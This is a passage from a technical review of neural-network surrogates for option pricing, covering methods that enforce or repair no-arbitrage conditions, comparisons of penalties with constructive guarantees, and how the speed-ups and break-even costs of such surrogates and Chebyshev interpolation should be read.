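| 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The penalties helped most at strikes outside the training range, where the no-arbitrage conditions supplied information that the quotes did not. But in 2008 a weight of 1 doubled the median error on the random half, and a weight of 10 increased errors on the worst days, raising the 95th percentile from 10.8 points with no penalty to 18.8. A weight of 10 should constrain the network more than a weight of 1, so its smaller median error than at a weight of 1 suggests that training sometimes stopped at a poor solution.

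The results do not support the abstract's description of the method as "guaranteeing the absence of arbitrage opportunities". With a penalty weight of 10, the median calendar and butterfly penalties were zero to the precision reported. But on the worst 5% of days in late 2008, the calendar penalty at the outer strikes was at least 14.1, compared with a median of 4.3 for networks trained without penalties. The paper also misprints Durrleman's condition, and if the code contains the same error, the butterfly figures miss some violations.

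Chataigner and colleagues trained a network on prices of DAX index options from August 2001, when the index was at about 5,600. They gave the penalty on the slope in maturity a weight of 100,000 and the penalty on the curvature in strike a weight of 1,000. The penalties lowered the root-mean-square error from 2.56 to 2.28 index points on the training prices and from 3.77 to 3.53 on the test prices.

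This is weak evidence that penalties improve accuracy. The test prices came from a smooth local volatility model that Chataigner and colleagues had fitted to the same quotes, so the test favours smooth surfaces. The penalised network's lower training error is also odd, because a network trained without penalties can reach any fit that a penalised one can. The optimiser probably stopped at different places, or minimised absolute errors while the table reports squared ones.

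Their main addition is a penalty on local volatility outside set bounds. A plain butterfly penalty is zero whenever g is positive, so it misses points like the one in the earlier example, where a small positive g gave a local volatility of 56%. An earlier manuscript of *Deep Local Volatility*, by Dixon, Crépey and Chataigner, set the bounds at 5% and 40%, which would penalise that point. Without bounds, the local volatility surface had spikes and changed erratically from one day to the next. The bounds made it much more stable and reduced the test error from 3.53 to 3.36.

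### Why penalties leave violations

Wiedemann and colleagues identify two reasons. The first is that the penalty stops acting as soon as a point satisfies the condition. If a slightly different shape would reduce the data error, the next training steps push the point back into violation until the penalty corrects it again. The network therefore hovers around the boundary, and some points are in violation when training ends. They call this constraint drift. In a separate problem with no data to fit, a penalised network reached a state without violations after about 2,000 steps and stayed there, which supports their explanation.

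The second reason is that the network can satisfy the condition at every penalty point and break it in between. When they used a network with sine activations, which can change direction quickly, the penalty fell almost to zero but violations remained between the points.

They measured the effect on a simpler condition, that a function of one variable never falls. The data were 100 noisy values of a function that falls slightly in its middle third, so the data conflict with the condition. They trained a small network 100 times with each method, from different random starts, imposing the condition at 200 points and testing it at 10,000.

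| Method | Runs without a violation | Mean absolute error on the data | Worst violation, average over runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 0.078 | 1.2 |
| Penalty | 2 | 0.092 | 0.0003 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 73 | 0.093 | 0.0002 |
| Neural slack variables | 100 | 0.096 | 0 |

The augmented Lagrangian method adjusts a separate weight for each point during training, but that weight falls towards zero once the point satisfies the condition, so drift can recur.

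The penalty method's violations were tiny compared with the function's true slope of about −0.4 in the middle third. All the methods aimed to keep the slope above a margin of 10⁻⁶, about 300 times smaller than the penalty method's typical worst violation. A larger margin might have eliminated violations in many more runs with little loss of fit. But for a local volatility model, even a tiny negative density makes the result undefined.

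### Neural slack variables

Wiedemann and colleagues train a second network alongside the pricing network. The second network's output, the slack, is always positive because its last step squares a number and adds a small positive amount. At each training step, the program draws a batch of data and a batch of points from the domain, then computes the pricing network's calendar and butterfly terms and the slack at those points. The loss is the data error plus the squared mismatch between the terms and the slack, and the program adjusts both networks to reduce it. It measures the mismatch relative to the size of the slack, so points close to violation count more than points far from it.

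The slack improves on an ordinary squared penalty because the second network is too small to match the constraint terms exactly. Some mismatch therefore remains after the violations disappear, and it keeps pulling the terms towards a positive target, which prevents drift. Since a small network varies smoothly, it also discourages dips between the sampled points. If the slack could take any positive value at every point, it would equal the constraint term wherever that term was positive, and the mismatch would reduce to an ordinary squared penalty.

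The second network therefore has to be the right size, because one that is too small distorts the fit. In one test with a second network 256 nodes wide, the slack collapsed to zero and the main network returned almost a constant. A second network with sine activations did not collapse in that test.

In their main application, Wiedemann and colleagues fitted a single network to 251 daily surfaces of Nasdaq-100 options. Each surface has a code of 32 numbers, and the network turns a code, a log-strike and a maturity into an implied volatility. They tested for arbitrage on the fitted surfaces, on surfaces from codes midway between fitted ones, and on surfaces from random codes.

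| Method | Mean absolute error (volatility points) | Points in violation, fitted surfaces | Points in violation, blended codes | Points in violation, random codes | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 1.00 | 0.056% | 0.033% | 0.049% | 1.1 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.78 | 0.12% | 0.11% | 0.15% | 1.2 |
| Neural slack variables | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |

The slack method was the only one without violations, and it had the smallest error. That error is an average over the training quotes, so the test does not measure how well the network estimates missing quotes. The error of 0.69 points is several times the spread of about 0.2 points on the most liquid index options, although the average includes options with wider spreads.

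The results get worse as the number of inputs in the condition grows. In a test on functions that should be convex in all their inputs, with 10,000 points sampled at each training step, the slack method was free of violations in all five runs with two inputs, three of five with three inputs, and none with four or five. The penalty method had violations in every run, and with four or five inputs its worst violations were three to five times as large as the slack method's. The no-arbitrage conditions are easier to enforce because they involve derivatives in only strike and maturity, but they still have to hold for every code or parameter set.

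Wiedemann and colleagues also state that their method does not formally guarantee that the conditions hold between the tested points. They recommend networks that satisfy the conditions by construction wherever a suitable design exists. In the test on a function that should never decrease, one such network had no violations and a smaller error than the slack method (0.085 against 0.096).

### Does consistency cost accuracy?

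Rodriguez Manzi tested a penalty on networks that fill gaps in volatility surfaces. It penalised the square of any negative second derivative of total variance with respect to log-strike. The table gives root-mean-square errors at the hidden points, in volatility points, with no penalty and with a penalty weight of 0.1. The networks for SPY options were pretrained on Heston surfaces.

| Network | Heston, no penalty | Heston, penalty | SPY, no penalty | SPY, penalty |
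|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| U-Net | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Convolutional network | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Fully connected network | 0.57 | 0.65 | not tested | not tested |
| Autoencoder, fully connected | 0.70 | 0.69 | not tested | not tested |
| Autoencoder, convolutional | 0.72 | 0.60 | not tested | not tested |

The thesis concludes that the penalty is "free" for convolutional networks on Heston surfaces, because it smooths out wiggles that the true surfaces do not have. The evidence that it improves accuracy is weak. The Heston figures come from one run per network, and the U-Net's average error over three runs without a penalty was 0.45, the same as its result with the penalty. In tests with three runs at each of several weights, the U-Net's error stayed at 0.44 up to a weight of 0.1. The convolutional network's error fell from 0.50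 to 0.47 at a weight of 0.05, a change not much larger than the variation between runs. The results better support the conclusion that a moderate penalty did not harm these two networks. The Transformer's error rose from 0.43 to 0.56 at a weight of 1, though training at that weight reached its limit of 500 passes before finishing.

On SPY surfaces, the penalty raised the error of all three networks by 24% to 37%. The share of points that failed the thesis's test for butterfly arbitrage fell from 42% to 22% for the Transformer, from 35% to 29% for the U-Net and from 33% to 24% for the convolutional network. Rodriguez Manzi attributes the loss of accuracy to real volatility smiles that are not convex.

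That explanation is plausible, but it means that the experiment does not measure how much accuracy is lost by removing arbitrage. The penalty acts on any concave stretch of total variance, even one without arbitrage, so flattening arbitrage-free stretches may account for much of the lost accuracy. Repeating the test with Durrleman's condition in the loss function would measure the accuracy lost by removing arbitrage itself.

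A model without arbitrage cannot exactly fit quotes that contain it. The changes needed to remove the arbitrage are often smaller than the bid-ask spread, however, and Ackerer and colleagues suggest a loss that ignores errors within the spread. If a surrogate's reference pricer is free of arbitrage, the surrogate can fit its targets without introducing any. Itkin's targets were exact Black-Scholes prices, so the increase in error there must have come from the network's limited size or from the penalty making training harder.

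## Networks that cannot give arbitrage, and repair of prices afterwards

Penalties make arbitrage rare, but how rare depends on the training run. A developer can instead choose a formula for the network that rules out arbitrage for any weights, even random, untrained ones. Such a network is called "arbitrage-free by construction", though some designs described this way meet only part of this standard.

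### Convex and monotone networks

The oldest approach, from work by Dugas, Bengio and colleagues that van den Berg cites, builds monotonicity and convexity into the network's formula. Let κ = K/F be the ratio of strike to forward, and divide each call price by D·F as before. One version of the design is then

c(κ, T) = Σᵢ e^(aᵢ) · ζ(bᵢ − e^(mᵢ)·κ) · h(dᵢ + e^(nᵢ)·T),

where ζ is softplus and h is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Training can choose any values for a, b, m, d and n. The exponentials are always positive, so each term is convex and falling in strike and rises with maturity. A sum of such terms has the same properties. This rules out negative butterflies and calendar spreads at every strike and maturity.

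But the formula does not enforce the lower bound on call prices. For example, halving every price in an arbitrage-free surface leaves the prices convex in strike and rising with maturity. With zero interest rates and a forward of $100, a call struck at $50 would then cost about $25, half its lower bound. Training on accurate prices makes so large an error unlikely, but whether prices satisfy the bound then depends on training. The positive weights also restrict the fit, because the terms cannot cancel one another.

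### Networks that return a density

A network can instead return a probability density for the asset price at expiry. If the density is non-negative, integrates to one and has the forward as its mean, the call prices computed from it meet every no-arbitrage condition at that maturity, including the price bounds. Van den Berg's GJR-GARCH surrogate uses a mixture of normal distributions, shifted to match the forward.

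The design guarantees arbitrage-free prices only for one maturity at a time, although Van den Berg describes the prices as "arbitrage-free by construction". The network takes maturity as an input and runs once for each maturity, and no constraint links its outputs across maturities. With random weights, the density for 11 steps can easily be narrower than the density for 10, which is a calendar arbitrage.

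The method does help prevent violations by multiplying the network's standardised return by the model's exact standard deviation, which grows with maturity. When variance is at its long-run level, total variance rises by 10% from step 10 to step 11, so the network's own standard deviation would have to shrink by almost 5% to reverse the rise. For a normal distribution, the surrogate's test error is equivalent to only about a 0.08% error in standard deviation. At 1,000 steps the margin is much thinner, because one more step raises the exact standard deviation by only 0.05%. Errors at neighbouring maturities should largely cancel, so violations near the forward are probably rare. They are more likely in the wings, where the mixture's tails are least accurate. The accuracy tests would not detect violations, because the tests compare probabilities at one maturity at a time.

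The training data do not guarantee the calendar condition either. The condition holds if the asset price, divided by its forward, is a martingale, meaning a process whose expected future value always equals its present value. In a GARCH model, this requires correcting the return at every step by an amount that depends on the current variance. A single shift for each maturity gives the right forward but does not make the process a martingale.

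### Densities in convex order

The calendar condition requires the densities at successive maturities to be in convex order. When prices are measured in units of the forward, this means that every call is worth at least as much under the later density as under the earlier one. Kellerer proved in 1972 that a martingale with a given set of densities exists exactly when they are in this order.

Buehler, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *SANOS*, turn this into a method for fitting a day's quotes. SANOS is not itself a neural network, but networks can use it as their last step. It places probabilities qᵢ on a list of strikes Kᵢ at each maturity. If the asset could end only at those strikes, call prices would be straight lines between them, which is free of arbitrage but gives implied volatilities that are too high between the strikes. SANOS therefore spreads each probability over a lognormal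 distribution centred on its strike:

C(K) = Σᵢ qᵢ · BS(Kᵢ, K, ηV).

BS(s, k, v) is the Black-Scholes price of a call with asset price s, strike k and total variance v. V, the market's total variance at the forward, must rise with maturity, and η sets the amount of smoothing. Between two maturities, the price is a weighted average of the formulas at each, with the weight shifting steadily to the later one.

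Buehler and colleagues prove that this surface is free of static arbitrage at every strike and maturity if the probabilities are in convex order. This condition is a finite list of linear inequalities because call prices need to be compared only at the later maturity's strikes. Between those strikes the later prices are straight lines, and the earlier prices are convex, so they lie below each line if they do so at both ends. The model's prices are also linear in q, so finding the best fit is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly and without getting stuck in local minima.

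On S&P 500 options from 6 May 2025, the method fitted 1,000 contracts across 48 maturities in under a second. Its prices fell inside the bid-ask spread for 91.4% of the contracts, and the median miss among the others was 21% of the half-spread. These errors are measured on the same quotes used in the fit, and Buehler and colleagues chose options with strikes near the current index level.

Some of the fitting errors come from the smoothing. When η is zero, the model reduces to straight lines and can match any arbitrage-free quotes, but as η approaches one, it can fit only options at the forward. At the recommended value of 0.25, the largest error on one set of one-day options was 40% of the spread.

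Two variations weaken the guarantee. Giving each strike its own amount of smoothing would improve the fit, but Buehler and colleagues give an example in which prices rise with maturity at all three model strikes (0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the forward) and fall with maturity at strikes above 1.6. Their software also offers a looser version of the convex-order test, applied to the smoothed prices. They find this version more natural numerically, but it does not rule out calendar arbitrage.

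A network that outputs q directly would have to satisfy the inequalities. Buehler and colleagues therefore give another set of parameters, called discrete local volatilities, that only have to be non-negative, so any network with positive outputs can supply them. A matrix built from these volatilities moves probability outwards from one maturity to the next without changing the mean, so convex order holds automatically.

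### Additive martingales

Building the asset price from independent steps also gives convex order. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Arbitrage-Free Implied Volatility Surface Reconstruction via Additive Martingales* to fill in a whole surface from nine quotes. Their network, ADDMART, maps the quotes to a distribution for the change in the log price over each of 30 periods that together cover two years. Each distribution is a mixture of eight normals.

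A fixed calculation then adds up the changes by convolution, which gives the distribution of a sum of independent variables. It exponentiates the sum and divides by the mean, so that the expected price equals the forward. The price is then a product of independent positive factors, each with mean one, which is a martingale whatever the network outputs. Luo and colleagues prove that the surface meets the static conditions up to two years, with prices interpolated linearly between maturities.

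ADDMART was trained on quotes for three exchange-traded funds and four large technology shares, and tested on later dates. The table gives averages over the seven assets for the daily data. HyperIV, a network trained with arbitrage penalties, also works from nine quotes. SSVI (a version of SVI that covers all maturities) and Ackerer and colleagues' penalised network need a separate fit for each surface.

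| Method | Mean absolute error (volatility points) | Calendar checks failed, by asset | Butterfly checks failed, by asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADDMART | 1.65 | 0 | 0 |
| HyperIV | 1.72 | 0.60–2.62% | 1.63–8.17% |
| SSVI | 3.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Ackerer and colleagues' method | 5.53 | 0–0.005% | 0–0.064% |

The guarantee reduced accuracy only a little here, with HyperIV slightly better on liquid options near the forward (1.27 points against 1.29). But on a one-year Nvidia surface, HyperIV's volatilities were accurate while the negative parts of its density added up to 21.8% in probability.

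The theorem holds only if the code computes the full convolution. Adding two changes doubles the range of possible values, so the grid that stores the distribution has to grow. Luo and colleagues also tried cutting the result back to the original grid, and a common shortcut in which probability that runs off one end of the grid reappears at the other. On SPY, 3.9% of calendar checks failed with the first method and 3.7% with the second. The volatility errors hardly changed, and the second method was slightly more accurate than the full convolution, so an accuracy test would not reveal the loss of the guarantee.

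Because the model's steps are independent, their sum becomes more symmetrical as more are added. This flattens the model's smile at long maturities, and Luo and colleagues report lower accuracy on long-dated options. They also say that the convolutions and the conversion to implied volatility are too slow for ultra-high-frequency use.

### Averages of valid surfaces

All the static conditions are linear in prices, so a weighted average of arbitrage-free price surfaces, with non-negative weights that sum to one, is also arbitrage-free. Its prices are those of a market where a random draw at the start decides which of several models the asset will follow. An average of arbitrage-free volatility surfaces, however, can allow arbitrage.

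Noguer i Alonso uses this in a network that stores a list of valid surfaces, called anchors, and returns only the weights for averaging them. The paper proves that, with enough anchors, such a network can approximate any continuous map from a closed, bounded set of inputs to valid surfaces as closely as desired. The proof does not establish how many anchors this takes, and the paper reports no numerical results. The anchors also limit the network's output. If no anchor has an implied volatility above 40%, no average of them does, so the network cannot represent a crisis with implied volatility at 60%.

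Kratsios, Limmer and colleagues (*AFNO*, 2026) use a SANOS-type decoder in a network that accepts either a whole surface or a varying number of quotes. They prove that the network gives an arbitrage-free surface whatever its weights, and that it can approximate any map that produces valid surfaces and whose output changes at a bounded rate with its input. The trained network returns a surface in one pass, whereas SANOS solves a linear programme for each new set of quotes. In their experiments, a trading program trained on a standard network's surfaces concentrated on false arbitrage in them and lost money.

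They also prove that a surface with arbitrage need not have a nearest arbitrage-free one, and conclude that correcting a network's output cannot in general remove arbitrage. For example, suppose the asset ends at n with probability 1/n and at zero otherwise, so that its mean is 1. A call struck at K then costs 1 − K/n. As n grows, the price approaches 1 at every strike, but a surface with every price equal to 1 has arbitrage. On any bounded range of strikes, there are arbitrage-free surfaces as close to this one as desired, but none is the closest.

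Correction can still be useful in practice despite this result, because a bank does not need the nearest valid surface, and a valid one that is almost as near always exists. The difficulty does not arise when the bank corrects a finite list of prices.

### Repairing a list of prices

Cohen and colleagues wrote their repair method for market quotes and suggest using it on prices from neural networks as well. Let c be the list of prices. The no-arbitrage inequalities have the form A·c ≥ b, where A and b depend only on the strikes and maturities. The method finds the changes ε that

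minimise Σⱼ |εⱼ| subject to A·(c + ε) ≥ b.

This is again a linear programme. It always has a solution, because Black-Scholes prices satisfy the inequalities for any list of options. Minimising the sum of absolute changes, rather than of squares, tends to alter a few prices and leave the rest alone. A second version accounts for the bid-ask spread. It applies the same small penalty to moving any option's price to its bid or ask, and a much larger penalty to each cent beyond that.

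For currency surfaces of 117 prices, solving the programme took less than 0.05 seconds for euro-dollar and less than 0.1 seconds for dollar-real. Setting up the inequalities usually took up to 0.4 seconds more. This is fast enough to clean a day's quotes. However, a surrogate returns a surface in a fraction of a millisecond, so repairing every surface that an optimiser tries during calibration would remove most of the speed gain.

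The smallest repair is also a poor estimate of the right price. In the three-strike example, the middle price is 4 cents too high and the butterfly costs −1.1 cents. Lowering the middle price by one cent adds two cents to the butterfly, so the programme lowers it by only 0.55 cents, which brings the butterfly to zero and leaves the middle price 3.45 cents too high. The density around that strike is then also zero, so the local variance is infinite. Requiring each butterfly to cost at least a small positive amount avoids the infinite variance and keeps the problem linear.

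Repair covers only the options on the list. If two desks repair different lists, they may assign different prices to the same option, and the combined list can contain arbitrage. The repaired prices are also piecewise linear in the original prices. The slope changes whenever a different inequality becomes binding, so Greeks computed through the repair jump at those points.

### A guarantee against a penalty

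*Beyond Surrogate Modeling* (Chataigner, Cousin and colleagues, 2022) compared a method with provable constraints against two that use penalties, on S&P 500 puts from May 2019 (1,720 quotes for fitting and 1,725 for testing). The first method, a Gaussian process, sets prices on a grid of 100 strikes by 25 maturities and interpolates linearly between them. If the grid prices are convex in strike and non-decreasing in maturity, so is the whole interpolated surface. The method does not impose the other arbitrage bounds, so a surface with every price halved would still satisfy its constraints. The other two methods were a neural network that outputs volatility, with penalties for arbitrage and for extreme local volatility, and the SSVI formula, also fitted with penalties.

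They then derived a local volatility model from each surface and used it to reprice the test options, once by simulation and once with an equation solver. The errors are root-mean-square errors in implied volatility, in percent.

| | SSVI | Gaussian process | Penalised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test quotes, no constraints | 1.09 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Test quotes, with constraints | 1.52 | 0.57 | 1.29 |
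| Local volatility model, simulation | 8.69 | 19.76 | 2.95 |
| Local volatility model, equation solver | 6.88 | 7.86 | 3.43 |
| Seconds to fit, with constraints | 33 | 856 | 191 |

The Gaussian process fitted the quotes best, and its constraints did not reduce its accuracy. It was also the slowest method and gave the worst local volatility model. Its density is concentrated at the grid's strikes, so the local volatility has to be computed from differences over a coarser grid. The network's penalty on extreme local volatility kept its local volatility surface smooth. The network's simulation error was 2.95%, about the same as the test's own error of 2.90% when the true volatility was a constant 20%.

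None of the constrained methods showed a violation at the training or test points. Without constraints, SSVI had violations at 10.3% of the test points and the network had them at 1.0%. On this data, the proof gave no visible advantage over the penalties, and a bank that needed the local volatility model would have done better with the penalised network. However, one date is a small sample, and the check covered only quoted points.

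### What a static guarantee leaves open

An arbitrage-free surface can be far from market prices. When Luo and colleagues applied an ADDMART network trained on one asset to another without retraining, the average error was 5.5 volatility points, although every surface still met the static no-arbitrage conditions.

The guarantee does not determine the Greeks either. A delta depends on how the surface moves with the asset price, which cannot be inferred from today's surface alone. For example, the one-month call struck at 100 has a volatility of 20% on an arbitrage-free surface whose smile falls by 0.4 points per dollar of strike. If the volatility at each strike stays the same when the asset rises by a dollar, the delta is 0.51. If the smile moves with the asset, the call's volatility rises by 0.4 points, which adds about 4.6 cents to its price and makes the delta 0.56.

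European option prices also do not determine the prices of many exotic contracts, because they fix the distribution of the asset price at each maturity but not the paths between maturities. Suppose an asset at 100 moves to 90 or 110 with equal probability, and later ends at 80, 100 or 120 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. In one model, an asset at 90 never moves to 120, while in another it does so with probability 0.1. Both models can be martingales with these distributions, so they give the same price for every European option expiring on either date. But a call struck at 100 that takes effect only if the asset is at 90 on the first date is worth nothing in the first model and $1 in the second.

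American options raise the same difficulty, because the decision to exercise depends on what the option may be worth later. SANOS covers only European options. Van den Berg's surrogate does not price early-exercise or path-dependent contracts. Luo and colleagues convert the American options in their data to equivalent European volatilities, so their theorem applies to the converted surface.

### Surfaces that move through time

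A bank that simulates future surfaces needs each one to be free of static arbitrage and the sequence to be free of dynamic arbitrage. Even the first condition is hard to meet when random shocks drive the model. Noguer i Alonso proves that if a surface lies on the edge of the valid set, for instance because a butterfly costs exactly zero, a normally distributed shock breaks the condition with a probability that tends to one half as the time step shrinks. The drift (the average movement) shrinks in proportion to the time step, but the random part shrinks only with the square root of the time step, so over a short step the random part dominates, and it is as likely to move the surface out of the valid set as into it. Penalties in training do not change this, and repairing a surface with the smallest possible change puts it exactly on that edge.

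Neural-SDE market models prevent static arbitrage by constraining how option prices move. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) describes a quantity that moves by a drift plus random noise, and in a neural SDE, neural networks supply both. Cohen, Reisinger and Wang (2023) describe option prices on a grid by a few factors, so that the no-arbitrage inequalities become flat boundaries around the permitted factor values. Near a boundary, the model shrinks the noise that points across it and turns the drift inwards, which keeps the factors inside.

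The grid in such models consists of fixed ratios of strike to asset price and fixed times to expiry. A contract bought today is off the grid tomorrow, so calculating its profit or loss requires an interpolated price. Buehler, Horvath and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *DYSANOS* by generating whole SANOS surfaces. They trained the model on 891 daily S&P 500 surfaces from January 2022 to August 2025. A list of 200 numbers describes each surface, and a simple autoregressive model generates each week's list from the previous week's plus noise. Every list gives a valid surface, so the noise does not have to be restricted to prevent arbitrage.

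Dynamic arbitrage must be removed in a separate step, and a market model with dozens of options and only a few sources of noise can usually remove it only approximately. In DYSANOS, Buehler and colleagues reweight the simulated paths until no instrument has an expected gain, which makes the path probabilities risk-neutral. They did this for the index and 48 options on 100,000 paths, and their tests found no remaining arbitrage. But they call the procedure brittle and unsuitable for production, because it is sensitive to numerical errors and overfitting and took repeated attempts. It also covers only those 49 instruments, so trades in other options could still earn a predictable profit on the simulated paths.

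## What the speed costs, and other fast approximations

Banks accept the risk of arbitrage and pricing errors because surrogates are fast. A published speed-up is the reference pricer's time divided by the surrogate's. It depends on the reference pricer, the accuracy required of it and the hardware, and it usually leaves out the time needed to generate the training data.

### Reading a speed-up

Van den Berg reports that the GJR-GARCH surrogate is about 400,000 times faster than simulation. Simulating a chain of 128 options (eight maturities with 16 strikes each) took about 48 seconds on six processor threads. The surrogate priced the same chain in about 0.1 milliseconds on only one thread.

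The time of 0.9 microseconds per price is for a small network whose test error is 1.18 times the noise floor. The most accurate network has a test error of 1.07 times the floor but takes 4.7 microseconds per price, which lowers the speed-up to about 80,000 times.

The accuracy of the simulation matters more. Ten million paths give the volatility of a one-month option struck at the forward to within about 0.01 points, a twentieth of the bid-ask spread on the most liquid options. With 100,000 paths, the error would be about half the spread, and the simulation would take about half a second, about 4,000 times as long as the surrogate.

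A surrogate's speed-up can change by a factor of a thousand depending on the reference pricer. The surrogate in *Fast catastrophe bond valuation with neural-network surrogates* prices 1,000 bonds in about 0.03 seconds, which is 14,000 to 19,000 times as fast as Monte Carlo simulation for two-year bonds with 12 coupons. The simulation has to estimate a separate probability for each payment date, so the surrogate is only 1,100 to 1,700 times as fast for one-year bonds without coupons. The paper's other benchmark, an equation solver, took about 200 hours for the 12-coupon bonds, so the surrogate is more than 20 million times as fast as that solver.

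The solver, the slower of the two benchmarks, was also the less accurate. For a two-year bond with eight coupons and gamma-distributed losses, it gives a price of 0.315 of face value, compared with 0.378 from the simulation and 0.382 from the network. The gamma distribution in this test has shape 1, so the losses are exponential and the price can be calculated exactly. If there are on average λ catastrophes a year and the average loss is β, the probability that total losses reach the threshold D by time T is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean λT exceeds an independent one with mean D/β. The price calculated this way is within 0.001 of the simulation's, so the solver was off by about 0.064, more than 20 times the network's average error.

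The exact sum takes a fraction of a millisecond and needs no training, so for these bonds it replaces the simulation better than the network does. No such formula exists for the paper's other case, lognormal losses, but Panjer's recursion, a standard actuarial method, computes the same probability on a grid of loss sizes without simulation.

### When the training data pay for themselves

Speed-ups usually count only the time the trained network takes to run. On this basis, *Surface-Driven Stochastic Volatility for Commodity Options* reports a factor of about 5,060 for 15 contracts, a total saving of about 14 seconds.

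Van den Berg's training and test data cover 163,840 parameter sets, each of which took about as much computation to simulate as one 48-second chain. Simulating them all on the same six threads would have taken 91 days, but van den Berg rented GPU servers for several days instead. The surrogate therefore saves computing time only after it has replaced about 163,840 simulated chains.

Only valuations with new parameters count towards this total, because one simulation prices every strike and maturity for a given parameter set, and pricing another strike saves almost nothing. Calibration reaches the total faster, since a Levenberg-Marquardt search over the model's six parameters needs seven chains per step, or 350 for 50 steps. The break-even point is therefore about 470 calibrations. A bank that calibrated the model daily would reach it on the first day with 500 shares, but would need almost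 two years with a single index.

If 100,000 paths are accurate enough for the desk, direct simulation takes a hundredth of the computation and the break-even point rises to about 47,000 calibrations. But the developer could then also use training data that takes less computation to generate, and fewer cases, since the first 10,000 or so provide most of the accuracy. Van den Berg's full data set is public, so later users do not have to regenerate it.

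Simulating 600,000 catastrophe-bond prices took 24 to 33 hours for each loss distribution, and choosing and training the networks added about eight and a half hours in total. Each network therefore saves time over direct simulation only after pricing about 700,000 bonds like those in its training set. According to the paper, direct simulation can be preferable for a single bond outside the training domain.

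The average error rises only a little near the edges of that domain, but the largest errors tend to be there. For lognormal losses, the worst error among 120,000 test bonds was 0.033, about 11 times the average. The maximum error is also 0.033 in each of the groups of bonds at the edge of the range for the interest rate, the catastrophe frequency, the threshold and the number of coupons, so it almost certainly comes from one bond that is near the edge in four of its five inputs at once. Such errors barely change an average taken along one edge at a time.

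### Chebyshev interpolation

A surrogate can be worth having before it breaks even, because it moves the computation to hours when the machines are idle. Gaß, Glau and colleagues (2016), in *Chebyshev Interpolation for Parametric Option Pricing*, make this point about another method that does the same with polynomials. Suppose that one input x varies, scaled to run from −1 to 1. The developer computes reference prices at the N + 1 nodes

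xₖ = cos(πk/N), for k = 0, 1, …, N,

and finds the polynomial of degree N that passes through them. A short sum gives its coefficients, so no training is needed. The nodes crowd together near the ends of the interval. With evenly spaced nodes, the polynomial can swing further and further from the true function near the ends as N grows, even for a function as smooth as 1/(1 + 25x²).

The error falls exponentially if the price is an analytic function of x, which means that a power series represents it around every point. Writing x = cos θ turns the polynomial into a sum of cosines, and the coefficients of an analytic function in such a sum shrink exponentially. The polynomial's error comes from the terms beyond N. More exactly, an analytic function extends to complex values of x inside an ellipse around the interval. If V is the function's largest absolute value there and ρ is the sum of the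 ellipse's half-axes, the error at every point of the interval is at most

4V·ρ^(−N)/(ρ − 1).

Each extra node divides this bound by ρ. The ellipse cannot contain a point where the price stops being smooth. A call struck at the forward has such a point at zero maturity, where its price behaves like √T. For maturities from 0.1 to two years, ρ is about 1.58, so 15 more nodes shrink the bound about a thousandfold. If the range starts at one week, ρ is only about 1.22 and the same reduction takes 34 more nodes. Gaß and colleagues warn that exponential convergence fails if maturities can be arbitrarily short. In their tests on European options with two varying inputs, in Heston and three other models, at most 676 nodes reduced the largest error to the order of 10⁻¹⁰.

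A bound on the error at every point is much stronger than the average error that network studies usually report. The polynomial's derivatives also converge, so errors in delta, gamma and the density vanish as N grows. Training a network on prices alone does not ensure that its derivatives converge.

The bound is hard to apply in practice because V and ρ are rarely known. Zeron Medina Laris and Ruiz (2018), in *Chebyshev Methods for Ultra-efficient Risk Calculations*, stop adding nodes when the last coefficients become small, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee convergence. The bound also assumes exact prices at the nodes. An interpolating polynomial passes through every noisy price, whereas a network can average out label noise across neighbouring examples.

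With one or two inputs, the polynomial is quick to build. Zeron Medina Laris and Ruiz priced a barrier option by simulation in 0.6 seconds and built its interpolant in 6.6 seconds, the time needed to simulate 11 prices. They report a 5.8-million-fold speed-up, but the break-even point of 11 prices is more useful to a bank. They also valued a Bermudan swaption, which can be exercised on several dates, in simulated market scenarios. Building the interpolants took 53 minutes and evaluating them took only seconds, so the calculation was 12 times as fast for 1,000 scenarios and about 1,200 times as fast for 100,000.

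In *Function approximations for counterparty credit exposure calculations*, Demeterfi, Glau and Wunderlich (2025) applied the method to exposure, the amount a bank would lose if the other party to a trade defaulted at a future date. They prove that the error the interpolant adds to common measures of exposure is no larger than its largest pricing error. With 10,000 scenarios, the calculation was 87 times as fast on average and 230 times as fast at best. In the hardest case, an option with early exercise and random volatility, it took 15 minutes instead of 11.5 hours, with errors below 1.2%.

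### What more inputs do

A full Chebyshev grid with n nodes for each of d inputs needs nᵈ reference prices. The table compares the size of such grids, at seven nodes per input, with the number of reference valuations that published approximations used.

| Approximation | Varying inputs | Reference valuations used | Full grid, seven nodes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network for catastrophe bonds | 5 | 600,000 | 16,807 |
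| Network for GJR-GARCH (maturities come free with each simulation) | 6 | 163,840 | 117,649 |
| Horvath and colleagues' network for rough Bergomi | 11 | 80,000 | 2 billion |
| Baschetti and colleagues' network for path-dependent volatility | 14 | 400,000 | 678 billion |

Seven nodes may be too few for some inputs, but the grid stops being practical somewhere between 6 and 11 inputs. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* puts the limit for Chebyshev polynomials at about 10 smooth inputs and gives no limit for neural networks.

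Zeron Medina Laris and Ruiz work for MoCaX Intelligence, a London company with a commercial interest in the Chebyshev method. In 2018 they argued that machine learning is inaccurate where training data are sparse, and that training may need more calls to the reference pricer than the calculation it is meant to speed up. Both criticisms are fair, and the second is decisive when few inputs vary. But the later networks in the table handle 11 and 14 inputs, where nobody could build the full grid that the Chebyshev bound requires. For a capital calculation with up to several hundred inputs, Zeron Medina Laris and Ruiz compress the inputs first, and the bound does not cover the error from that step.

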